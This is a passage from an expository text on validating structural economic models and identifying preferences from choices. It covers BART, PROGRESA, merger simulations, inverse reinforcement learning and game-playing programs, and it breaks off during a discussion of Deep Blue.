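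### Forecasting a railway before it opened

McFadden's forecast for BART is the most famous success. He used a logit model, in which the probability that a person chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the part of the option's utility that depends on measured things such as cost, walking time and waiting time. To forecast a new option, the analyst calculates its V from its cost and times and adds it to the sum. This works only if the new option leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two old ones unchanged, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. A new train must draw the same proportion of a person's trips from the car as from the bus.

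Kenneth Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, reported a test in which a similar model did less well. He estimated the model from the choices of 771 Bay Area workers before BART opened and used it to predict how a later sample would travel to work. The table compares his results with those McFadden gave in ACCESS Magazine (2002), with Train's categories combined to match McFadden's.

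| Share of work trips (%) | McFadden: predicted | McFadden: actual | Train: predicted | Train: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 6.8 |

Almost all of Train's error for BART came from overpredicting how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted that they would make up 7.53 per cent of the sample, but the actual figure was 0.63 per cent, or four people. Two models without the independence property still overpredicted public transport as a whole, by 22 and 35 per cent compared with 37 per cent for the logit, so that property was not the main problem. The error came partly from the data, because the walking times to bus stops were taken from a plan for a denser network in 1980 and were too short. Train had also assumed that unmeasured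 factors were the same for walking to BART as for walking to a bus. When he estimated a new model after BART opened, he found that unmeasured factors made walking to BART significantly less attractive.

The logit model could describe BART only as a new combination of times and costs that people already knew from buses and cars. Any structural forecast of a new option relies on describing it by features of existing options, and data from before the option was introduced cannot show whether that description leaves out something important.

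### Predicting a school subsidy from children's wages

A structural model faces a stronger test when an experiment measures the effect it has predicted. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) uses PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families to send their children to school. For the programme's evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages entered it and 186 served as controls. The payments averaged about a quarter of family income.

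Todd and Wolpin estimated their model without any data from families who were receiving the subsidy. Schooling had no direct price whose variation could have shown how families would respond to a payment. Children could work, however, so going to school meant giving up a wage, and child wages did vary. In a simplified version of the argument, a family has income y, the child could earn w, the subsidy is s, u is the utility of consumption, and a is the value the parents place on schooling. The child goes to school if

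u(y + s) + a > u(y + w)

An unsubsidised family with income y + s and a child who could earn w − s faces the same comparison. A family with an income of 100 pesos, a child's wage of 30 and a subsidy of 10 should therefore behave like an unsubsidised family with an income of 110 and a child's wage of 20. With this theory, researchers can identify which existing differences between families to use to predict the effects of a policy that doesn't exist yet.

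In the full model, which is much larger, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home, taking account of the effects on later years. For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted attendance within one percentage point of the actual rates, which were about 75 per cent. Even an accurate model could not reliably come this close, because the comparison involved only about 220 girls and 260 boys, and chance alone could easily move such a rate by three points.

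Predicting the subsidy's effects is a harder test of the model than predicting attendance rates, because most of these children would have attended anyway. For girls aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys it predicted a similar rise, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Among children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, it overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though the experimental estimates for these small groups were imprecise. The failure for boys may also be partly an artifact of the sample, which included only landless families, since the experimental effects for boys and girls were similar when families with land were included.

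Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict effects that the experiment could not measure. They predicted that the original subsidy would eventually raise schooling by 0.54 years for both sexes. An unconditional income of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve only about a fifth of this gain at roughly ten times the cost. If the programme stopped paying for the early grades and spent the money on larger payments from sixth grade, the gain would be about 25 per cent larger. In the model, payments for early grades still matter even though nearly all young children already attend, because they raise the family's income and so reduce the need for an older brother or sister to work.

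These forecasts assume that a peso of subsidy affects a family in the same way as a peso of a child's wages. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2010) estimated a rival model with data from the experiment itself. Todd and Wolpin note that data from subsidised families allowed the two kinds of income to have different effects in that model. Their own method could not allow this, because their data contained no subsidies.

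A structural model also has to outperform simpler models to show that its structure adds something. Todd and Wolpin cite two studies that made this comparison. In 1992 Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise found that a structural model forecast how many workers would retire when a firm offered a special bonus better than an ordinary statistical model did. Keane and Wolpin's 1997 model of young men's careers forecast white-collar employment better than a non-structural model but blue-collar employment worse.

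### Simulating mergers

Competition authorities use structural models to judge whether a merger will raise prices. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) explains that they have to compare what would happen with and without the merger before anyone has seen the merged firm's prices.

The two ferry companies show how a simulation works. At a fare of €10, each carries 300 passengers. A company that raises its fare by €1 loses 30 of them, and 10 of these move to the rival's boat. After a merger, the owner keeps those 10. If both boats charge a fare of p, each carries 500 − 20p passengers, and revenue is highest at €12.50, 25 per cent above the original fare.

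If only 5 of the 30 would switch boats, the 500 in the formula becomes 550. Each company still charges €10 and carries 300 passengers before the merger, but the merged company would charge €11, only 10 per cent more. The forecast depends on how many passengers regard the boats as substitutes, and the usual fares and passenger numbers are not enough to determine this. It also assumes that costs stay the same, that no third company enters, and that the two had not already been colluding.

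Weinberg and Hosken (2008), in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly*, simulated two American mergers, one between makers of syrup and one between makers of motor oil, using several demand models fitted to pre-merger data. They then estimated how prices had actually changed. The simulations ranked the mergers in the wrong order. They typically predicted price rises above 5 per cent for syrup and below 5 per cent for oil, but it was the oil merger that raised prices. The published version, *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (2013), reports that prices rose moderately after one merger and hardly changed after the other, and that some simulations came close to the direct estimates.

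Two mergers are too few to judge the method. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues studied 101 mergers among makers of packaged consumer goods. The simulated price changes were typically larger than the real ones, but full simulations were still more effective than structural presumptions, which are rules based on market structure, such as the merging firms' shares. Part of the overprediction may come from selection, because the sample contains only mergers that went ahead. If authorities blocked the mergers that looked most harmful for reasons outside the models, the remaining ones would tend to raise prices less than the simulations predict.

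On the causal view, this is a modest success because simulations give useful information about a change that has not happened, although readers can't rely on the exact size of a predicted price rise.

### Credibility and ambition

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 2010 that better research designs, such as experiments and natural experiments, had made empirical economics more credible. This design-based approach estimates one causal effect without modelling the decision behind it. Angrist and Pischke objected that structural estimates depend on long lists of assumptions that readers can't easily check. They accepted that every estimated effect is specific to its time and place, and recommended gathering more estimates in other settings.

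Their advice works for questions that someone can study repeatedly. The ferry company could toss its coin in several towns. But as Todd and Wolpin point out, a government can rarely test many versions of a subsidy or run an experiment long enough to see how many children families have. Michael Keane, whose paper Rust was discussing, replied that experimental work also relies on prior theoretical assumptions. Rust gives the example of unconfoundedness, the assumption that nothing unobserved affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. He finds it much more restrictive and questionable than the assumptions in older work on selection bias, which allowed for such unobserved factors. Selection bias is the distortion caused by differences between people who receive a treatment and those who don't.

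This reply is effective against observational studies that treat their data as if they came from an experiment. It is weaker against actual randomised experiments, because random assignment makes unconfoundedness true by design. A randomised experiment needs far fewer assumptions than a structural model, though it also answers fewer questions.

Rust admits that all structural models are false as literal descriptions. He wants critics to ask whether a model fits and forecasts better than its competitors, rather than whether it is misspecified. This is a reasonable test, and the studies of BART, PROGRESA and mergers apply parts of it. But a model that passes for one policy may fail for another. Todd and Wolpin's success in forecasting girls' attendance supports their forecast of the effects of a slightly larger subsidy much more strongly than their forecast of the effects of a bonus for finishing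 ninth grade.

The two camps have moved closer together. Galiani and Pantano recommend using some experimental variation to estimate a structural model and keeping the rest to test it. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* questions whether holding data back has a sound basis, but also warns of "structural data mining", in which researchers adjust a model until it fits. An economist who has already seen the experimental results can do this unintentionally, which makes the test much less valuable.

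### Behaving as if

Rust's model assumes that Harold Zurcher solved its equations when he decided whether to replace a bus engine, which he did not. Milton Friedman had defended unrealistic assumptions like this in 1953. He wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, and that a theory that assumes he does will predict his shots well. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to cover, not by how realistic its assumptions are.

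Critics answer that an "as if" theory doesn't explain. The formulas don't describe how the player chooses a shot, and if reasons are a separate kind of explanation, a model that attributes to him reasons he never had explains nothing. On the causal view, the theory can still explain how the shot depends on the positions of the balls, since moving them would change the shot as the formulas predict. It doesn't explain what would happen if the player were tired or the table sloped, unless it holds in those conditions too.

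The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to Friedman on practical grounds. Someone buying a used car would be wise to look under the bonnet as well as take a test drive, because the state of the engine shows how the car may perform on other roads and in later years. Similarly, checking assumptions helps an economist judge forecasts for conditions that nobody has observed.

McFadden suggests in Access Magazine that "as if" models often work because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their self-interest, even though they don't consciously maximize it and often couldn't. But people need experience to learn such rules, and McFadden notes that their perceptions are especially unreliable when they choose among unfamiliar options. An "as if" model therefore has least support when the options are new, such as a new railway or a new type of subsidy, which is when economists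 most want a structural forecast.

### How complete, restrictive and portable are economic models?

Each of the validation studies tests one model in one setting. Drew Fudenberg, Annie Liang and their co-authors have proposed measures that allow broader comparisons. Liang reviews this work, much of it her own, in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

Many of the comparisons use lotteries. Researchers ask people for the certainty equivalent of a lottery, the sure payment they would value equally. If a lottery pays zᵢ with probability pᵢ, a simple expected-utility model predicts

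certainty equivalent = (Σ pᵢ × zᵢ^α)^(1/α)

where α below 1 means that the person dislikes risk. With α = 0.5, an even chance of €100 or nothing is worth (0.5 × 10)² = €25. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, also allows people to misjudge probabilities. It replaces p with a weight such as

π(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, people treat a 1 per cent chance as if it were almost 5 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance as if it were about 44 per cent. The same lottery is then worth a little under €20.

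Completeness measures how much of the predictable variation a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best possible error)

The baseline is a naive prediction, such as the lottery's average payout. When many people have valued each lottery, a table of the average answer for each approximates the best possible prediction. If the baseline error is 100, the model's error is 40 and the best possible error is 20, the model achieves 60 of the 80 points of possible error reduction, so its completeness is 75 per cent. R² would compare the model with perfect prediction, which no model can achieve if people give different answers to the same question.

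Economic models are nearly complete for lotteries with two or three known outcomes, and for average rates of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They predict much less accurately than machine-learning algorithms for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in unfamiliar games. In one repeated game, a leading model of learning was only about 30 per cent complete. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita used an algorithm to discover that players sorted their actions into two classes and took account of which class they had recently used. Once they added this missing behaviour to the model, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

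A model can be complete merely because it can fit almost anything. To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and his co-authors generate random relationships between lotteries and valuations, fit the model to each as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the model can fit every pattern, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 for two-outcome lotteries. Its excellent fit there is therefore weak evidence that it describes how people judge risk. The same model rules out more patterns for lotteries with more outcomes, so a good fit there would be better evidence.

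The ferry's first-year records contain only two fares, so a straight line would fit any pair of average passenger counts, and its restrictiveness is 0. The structural account is slightly more restrictive. An economist can make it match any result of the coin-toss experiment in which fewer people cross at €22 than at €20, by choosing how many people consider the trip and the highest amount anyone would pay. The experiment could have refuted the account only by showing that the higher fare didn't reduce demand.

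Portability is closest to what defenders of structural models claim. Andrews and co-authors measure it by training a model on data from one setting, testing it on data from another, and averaging the error over many pairs. For choices about risk, machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models within a setting but worse across settings. The economic models did better when the training and test settings used different lotteries. Liang also cites a 2019 study by Gechter and others on conditional cash transfers, like those of PROGRESA, in which structural models led to better recommendations for new places than black-box methods did.

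This supports the causal view fairly directly. Experimenters decide which lotteries to offer, so a model that correctly predicts how people value new lotteries also predicts the effects of new interventions. The evidence so far covers choices about risk and cash transfers, and Liang says more work is needed to establish how widely the result holds. The most restrictive model is not always the most portable, since a false restriction causes errors in every new setting.

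### Has a network that predicts orbits learned Newton's law?

Vafa and colleagues (2025), whose work Liang describes, tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the underlying structure. They used physics, where the correct structure is known. They trained a neural network on the movements of planets until it predicted orbits almost perfectly, then trained it further on a small dataset for a task that required Newton's mechanics. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one extrapolated poorly, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to its original data.

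A simpler case shows how this can happen. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, Newton's law of gravity gives the time for one orbit as

T = 2π × √(r³ / (G × M))

where G is a constant of nature. Someone who had studied only our solar system could find that T² = k × r³ and estimate k very accurately. With T in years and r in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, k is 1. The rule predicts every planet here, but k contains the mass of the Sun. Around a star with four times that mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would take half a year, and the rule would still give a full year. The rule fails in the same way as the forecasting equations that Lucas criticised, because its fitted number depends on something that has changed.

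In an earlier experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi rides in New York. It usually found the shortest route between two points, but when they reconstructed the street map implied by its routes, the map looked little like the city and included physically impossible streets. Other researchers have obtained more favourable results, finding for example that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Liang concludes that whether a network seems to have learned the right structure can depend on the test, and that accurate prediction is not enough to show that it has.

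Newton's law explains more than the rule with a fitted k, even though planets have no goals or beliefs. It separates the star's mass from the planet's distance, so it remains correct when either changes. A structural model in economics can explain more than an estimated effect for the same reason, if it correctly separates people's preferences from their circumstances.

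## How much about a decision-maker's goals can be recovered from choices?

A structural model can separate people's preferences from their circumstances only if their choices contain enough information. Economists call this the problem of identification. A quantity is identified if, under the researcher's assumptions, unlimited, error-free data would be consistent with only one value for it. If it is not identified, collecting more data of the same kind will not determine its value.

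Suppose the owner of an old ferry decides every year whether to overhaul it. An overhaul costs €3,000 and makes the boat sound for the following year. Without one, the boat will be worn that year. A sound boat earns €10,000 a year and a worn one €6,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra €4,000 next year is worth €3,600 today, so an overhaul leaves the owner €600 better off. This is true whether the boat is sound or worn now, because its present condition doesn't affect its condition next year.

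The owner also reacts to things an economist can't see, such as a busy month at the boatyard. If these shocks have the distribution Rust assumed in his study of bus engine replacement, with a scale of €1,000, the probability of an overhaul is 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or 64.6 per cent. Suppose an economist has unlimited records of the boat's condition and the owner's decisions but has never seen the accounts. Can the economist work out what the owner wants?

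### What the records leave open

Let Q(s, a) be the total value of action a when the boat is in condition s, which means this year's payoff plus the discounted value of all later years. For shocks with scale σ,

σ × log[P(overhaul) / P(leave)] = Q(s, overhaul) − Q(s, leave)

The records therefore reveal the difference between the two values, 0.6σ. They don't show how much of that difference arises this year and how much later. If c is the cost of an overhaul and D is the extra amount that a sound boat earns, both in thousands of euros, the economist knows only that

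c = βD − 0.6σ

This is one equation with four unknowns. Every row of the following table fits the records perfectly.

| Assumed discount factor β | Assumed scale of shocks σ | Assumed extra earnings D | Implied cost of an overhaul c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | €1,000 | €4,000 | €3,000 |
| 0.5 | €1,000 | €4,000 | €1,400 |
| 0.9 | €2,000 | €4,000 | €2,400 |
| 0.9 | €1,000 | €0 | −€600 |

In the last row, the owner gains nothing from a sound boat but enjoys overhauls as much as a gift of €600.

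Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is general. They credit Rust with showing in 1994 that models of this kind are not identified. The data determine the payoffs only after the researcher has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option. For the ferry, the reference option is leaving the boat alone, and D is the difference between its payoffs in the two conditions. Exactly one set of remaining payoffs then fits the data, but if the researcher fixes these things differently, another set fits equally well.

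Choices alone cannot reveal every payoff, because there are more payoffs than independent choice probabilities. With A actions and X observable situations, there are A × X payoffs but only (A − 1) × X independent probabilities. Rust's bus model has two actions and 90 mileage steps, so it has 180 payoffs and 90 independent probabilities. Rust reduced the number of unknown payoffs by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and by measuring running costs relative to those of a new engine.

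Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's finding that a model of people who ignore the future can always reproduce the choices of people who plan ahead. With β = 0, the ferry equation gives c = −€600 for any value of D. Rust had to restrict how costs could vary with mileage before he could test whether Harold Zurcher ignored the future.

Magnac and Thesmar show that once researchers have fixed the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, they can use choices to recover the value of taking an option now and the reference option next time, relative to taking the reference option both times. In the first and last rows of the table, overhauling the boat this year but not next is worth €600 more than leaving it alone both years.

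All of this assumes that people's expectations are correct. If the owner could be wrong about what an overhaul achieves, the owner's beliefs would be another unknown for the economist.

### The same limit in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Often nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward, for example for a robot scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of people who do the task well and infers a reward function that would account for it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the method. Researchers at Google used 110 million trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, and using this function improved the quality of recommended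 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

John Rust, the economist who studied the bus engines, and Rawat show in their survey that economics and machine learning arrived at nearly the same model independently. Economists assume unobserved shocks, while machine-learning researchers assume that people randomize. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) begins by proving that the standard models are equivalent. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) adds that the inferred rewards are identical under both interpretations, and that the main difference is in purpose. Economists need the exact reward function to predict behaviour under changed conditions, such as after a shop sends a customer a coupon, while machine-learning researchers can often accept a weaker condition.

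Machine-learning researchers had met the identification problem from the other direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked how a designer could alter a program's rewards without changing the best way to behave. Take any function h that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

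where s′ is the next state and E[h(s′)] is its expected potential after action a. The transformation adds the discounted expected potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one.

It leaves choices unchanged. To prove this, let V be the value function under r, and suppose that the value function under r′ is V − h. The value of action a is then

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s) + βE[V(s′) − h(s′)]
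= r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)] − h(s)
= Q(s, a) − h(s)

The value of every action available in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. The value of the state also falls from V(s) to V(s) − h(s), as supposed. Since the Bellman equation has only one solution, V(s) − h(s) is the correct value function.

For the ferry, let the potential be 4 when the boat is sound and 0 when it is worn. The table gives the rewards in thousands of euros. The original rewards describe an investor who pays for overhauls because they raise profits, while the transformed rewards describe an owner who enjoys tinkering with the boat.

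| Condition and action | Investor | Tinkerer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, leave | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 6 |
| Sound, overhaul | 7 | 7 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = 6.6 |
| Worn, leave | 6 | 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 6 |
| Worn, overhaul | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 6.6 |

The tinkerer likes overhauling the boat and doesn't care what condition it is in. An economist who assumed that leaving the boat alone pays €6,000 in either condition would recover exactly these rewards. Both owners overhaul the boat in 64.6 per cent of years.

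Now the yard loses its best mechanic, so an overhaul leaves the boat sound only half the time. For the investor, an overhaul still costs €3,000 but is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × €4,000 = €1,800. Its advantage falls from €600 to −€1,200, and the probability that the investor chooses it falls from 64.6 to 23 per cent. The tinkerer still gains €600 from every overhaul, so the tinkerer's probability stays at 64.6 per cent. The two reward functions imply the same choices only under the old transition rule, because the tinkerer's rewards include the expected potential calculated with that rule.

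Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward function from how people drive in a city. If the designers fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside. Lucas had criticised economists' forecasting equations for the same fault, and a model with a reward function can still have it.

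Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the environment, a researcher can't guarantee that any other change to the rewards will preserve the best behaviour, except multiplying them all by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) extended this work by describing every change to the rewards that preserves the best behaviour in a given task.

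### Which forecasts survive

An economist who wants a forecast may not need to know which reward function is correct. If all the reward functions that fit the data give the same forecast, the data identify the forecast but not the goals.

Suppose the government pays a grant of €1,000 for each overhaul. This adds the same amount to the investor's and the tinkerer's rewards, so the two reward functions still differ only by the potential terms. The proof still applies, and both owners raise their probability of an overhaul to 83 per cent. The proof also holds if the government bans one of several actions, provided the ban doesn't change what the remaining actions lead to. It fails if the transition rule changes, or if a policy multiplies the payoffs of only one action.

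Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive a condition that covers almost any change a researcher might want to study. They illustrate it with a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it enters and a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers seldom have data on these amounts, so they usually assume one of them is zero. The table shows a simulated case in which the true values are known. Its probabilities are for a firm that is outside the market when demand is low.

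| | True model | Scrap value assumed to be 0 | Fixed cost assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With a 10 per cent cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

If the true entry cost is 9, a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10 per cent cut are the same policy. All three models give the right answer when the researcher describes the policy as a fixed amount. When it is described as a percentage, the model without a scrap value predicts less entry, because its entry cost is negative and shrinking a negative cost raises the cost of entry, as a tax would. The model without a fixed cost has such a large entry cost that a 10 per cent cut amounts to a subsidy far larger than 0.9.

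This distinction matters for Rust's demand curve for bus engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that replacement costs might vary with mileage, for instance because the old engine's scrap value does. If such costs all rose by 10 per cent, we could not predict Zurcher's response from his past decisions alone. Rust's forecast therefore depends on his assumption that a replacement costs the same at every mileage. Stating the price rise in dollars doesn't solve the problem, because Rust used his estimate of the replacement cost to convert the model's units into dollars.

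The same restrictions can change estimates from real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied how American landowners choose between growing crops and other uses. They first assumed, as an earlier method had, that keeping land out of crops or taking it out costs nothing, and estimated that replanting a field that had crops the year before costs an average of $722 an acre. They then replaced that assumption with data on farmland resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the land's value to its owner. The replanting estimate rose to $1,229 an acre, and they estimated that taking a field out of crops costs $2,380 an acre. The confidence intervals are wide, but a statistical test rejected the original assumption.

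Both versions predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But if the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertilizer tax, one version predicts more land under crops and the other predicts less. The resale prices are better than an arbitrary zero, but they measure the value of land correctly only if the land market works as the researchers assume, with many similar buyers competing for each field.

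Some forecasts are safer when the researcher knows part of the payoffs from elsewhere. In the simulated market, the researcher can calculate operating profits from prices and quantities. All three models then produce the same forecast for a change in how demand fluctuates, even though this changes a transition rule. By contrast, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the effect of giving firms in one market the entry costs estimated for another usually isn't identified. Forecasting the effect of a new option requires its payoffs and consequences to be combinations of those of existing options. McFadden assumed something close to this when he forecast the use of BART.

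Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the data may determine how people would respond to a policy without determining how much better or worse off they would be. If the policy is a subsidy of a known amount, the data determine both.

### Unusual goals or bad planning?

So far the ferry owner has chosen the best action every year. A researcher who assumes that people don't make mistakes will read any mistakes as preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which errors each of several popular models can tolerate, and how much ambiguity remains when a model is right. Its results apply to any algorithm that relies on one of these models, however good the algorithm is. The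 paper concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate either the errors in the models or the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a more radical argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the person's goals into behaviour and includes all their biases and limitations. They then assume an observer knows the person's behaviour, π, perfectly, and ask which pairs (p, R) satisfy p(R) = π.

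Any reward function R fits the person's behaviour π, because some planner ignores R and produces π anyway. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the observer can always attribute the new behaviour to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine trying to help this person can't limit the harm it might do, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

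Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward function. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour:

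- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards from the previous pair reversed in sign

A believable account of someone's goals and biases must contain more than this, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. Even if an observer could exclude them, every believable pair has an opposite that produces the same choices. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The ferry owner could be a fairly competent investor, or someone who wants a worn-out, unprofitable boat but usually makes choices that prevent this.

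The argument about simplicity is only partly formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the believable account of a person's goals is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. Still, anyone who picks a language because it favours believable accounts has already decided which accounts are believable.

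Reversing the pair doesn't change the forecasts, even in other environments, as long as each planner specifies what the person would do there. It matters when somebody wants to know whether a policy makes the owner better off, because the original and reversed pairs imply opposite answers. Economists avoid the problem by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, which observation can't establish. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many such assumptions.

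### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The usual remedy in economics is a normalisation, which fixes the payoff of one option in every situation. This is most convincing when there is a reason for the value chosen. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serial stories online and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers assume that a reader who stops gets a payoff of zero from the story and never returns. That is plausible, though it ignores that some readers may have better alternatives than others. The negative entry cost above came from assuming a zero payoff from leaving for a firm that had equipment to sell.

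The study of readers uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method designed to separate the reward from the potential. In an earlier test of the method, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained only to imitate successful movement failed completely, while one trained on the recovered reward learned to crawl. However, the proof that the method works holds only if transitions are predictable and rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. On the ferry, this would exclude both the tinkerer, who enjoys overhauls, and the investor, who pays for them. Readers' rewards also depend on their actions, so Lee, Sudhir and Wang need their assumption about stopping.

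Watching the same person in different environments can replace a normalisation. If the economist observes the investor before and after the yard loses its mechanic, there are two equations:

0.9D − c = 0.6
0.45D − c = −1.2

Subtracting one from the other gives D = 4, so c = 3. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determine the rewards up to a constant. If the environments are very similar, small errors in the measured probabilities produce large errors in the rewards. The calculation also assumes that the owner knows the yard's work has got worse. An investor who didn't know would keep overhauling the boat in 64.6 per cent of years, and the economist would mistake the investor for a tinkerer.

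When a decision-maker's goal is obvious, researchers can take it as known and infer beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. They estimated what the players believed about the effect of serving in different directions, and attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Other researchers specify particular errors in advance, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate them together with the preferences. But Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimize or from irrational beliefs.

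Recent methods that combine the two fields mostly make estimation faster or more flexible. Adusumilli and Eckardt, cited in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), adapted a technique from reinforcement learning to estimate economic models without requiring the researcher to specify the transition rule. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods still assume people's expectations are correct. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain use neural networks to handle very large numbers of situations, but their method too needs an option whose payoff the researcher already knows.

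A researcher who can't defend an exact assumption can report a range of answers. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study how informative such ranges are, since the data determine a single answer for only a narrow set of forecasts. In the ferry example, suppose the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, but knows only that a sound boat earns between €0 and €5,000 a year more than a worn one. The probability of an overhaul after the yard loses its mechanic then lies between 16 and 65 per cent. This range is wide, but it rules out an increase in overhauls.

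## Can a game-playing program be read as an economic model of a player?

The rules of chess, shogi and Go fix what every move does to the board, and both players presumably want to win. Economists usually have to assume both the rules and the players' goals. Igami chose programs for these games to compare machine learning with structural economics. He writes a player's payoff as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. In principle, backward induction could solve such a game by starting from finished games and working back to the best move in every earlier position. But chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, shogi 10⁷¹ and Go 10¹⁷¹, which is too many for any computer to work through.

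Programmers approximate the solution instead. They build a value function, which here measures the chance of winning from a position, or a policy, which gives the probability of each move. Igami argued that economists already knew these methods.

| Part of the program | How the developers set its parameters | Igami's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's evaluation function (chess) | Adjusted 8,150 by hand | A calibrated value function |
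| Bonanza's evaluation function (shogi) | Fitted up to 50 million to 50,000 professional games | A value function estimated by Rust's method |
| AlphaGo's first policy network (Go) | Fitted 4.6 million to 160,000 online games | Conditional choice probabilities |
| AlphaGo's value network (Go) | Fitted them to 30 million positions from games the program played against itself | A value function estimated by simulation |

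### Deep Blue and Bonanza

Deep Blue, the IBM system that defeated the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in 1997, gives each position a score:

V(s) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₈₁₅₀x₈₁₅₀

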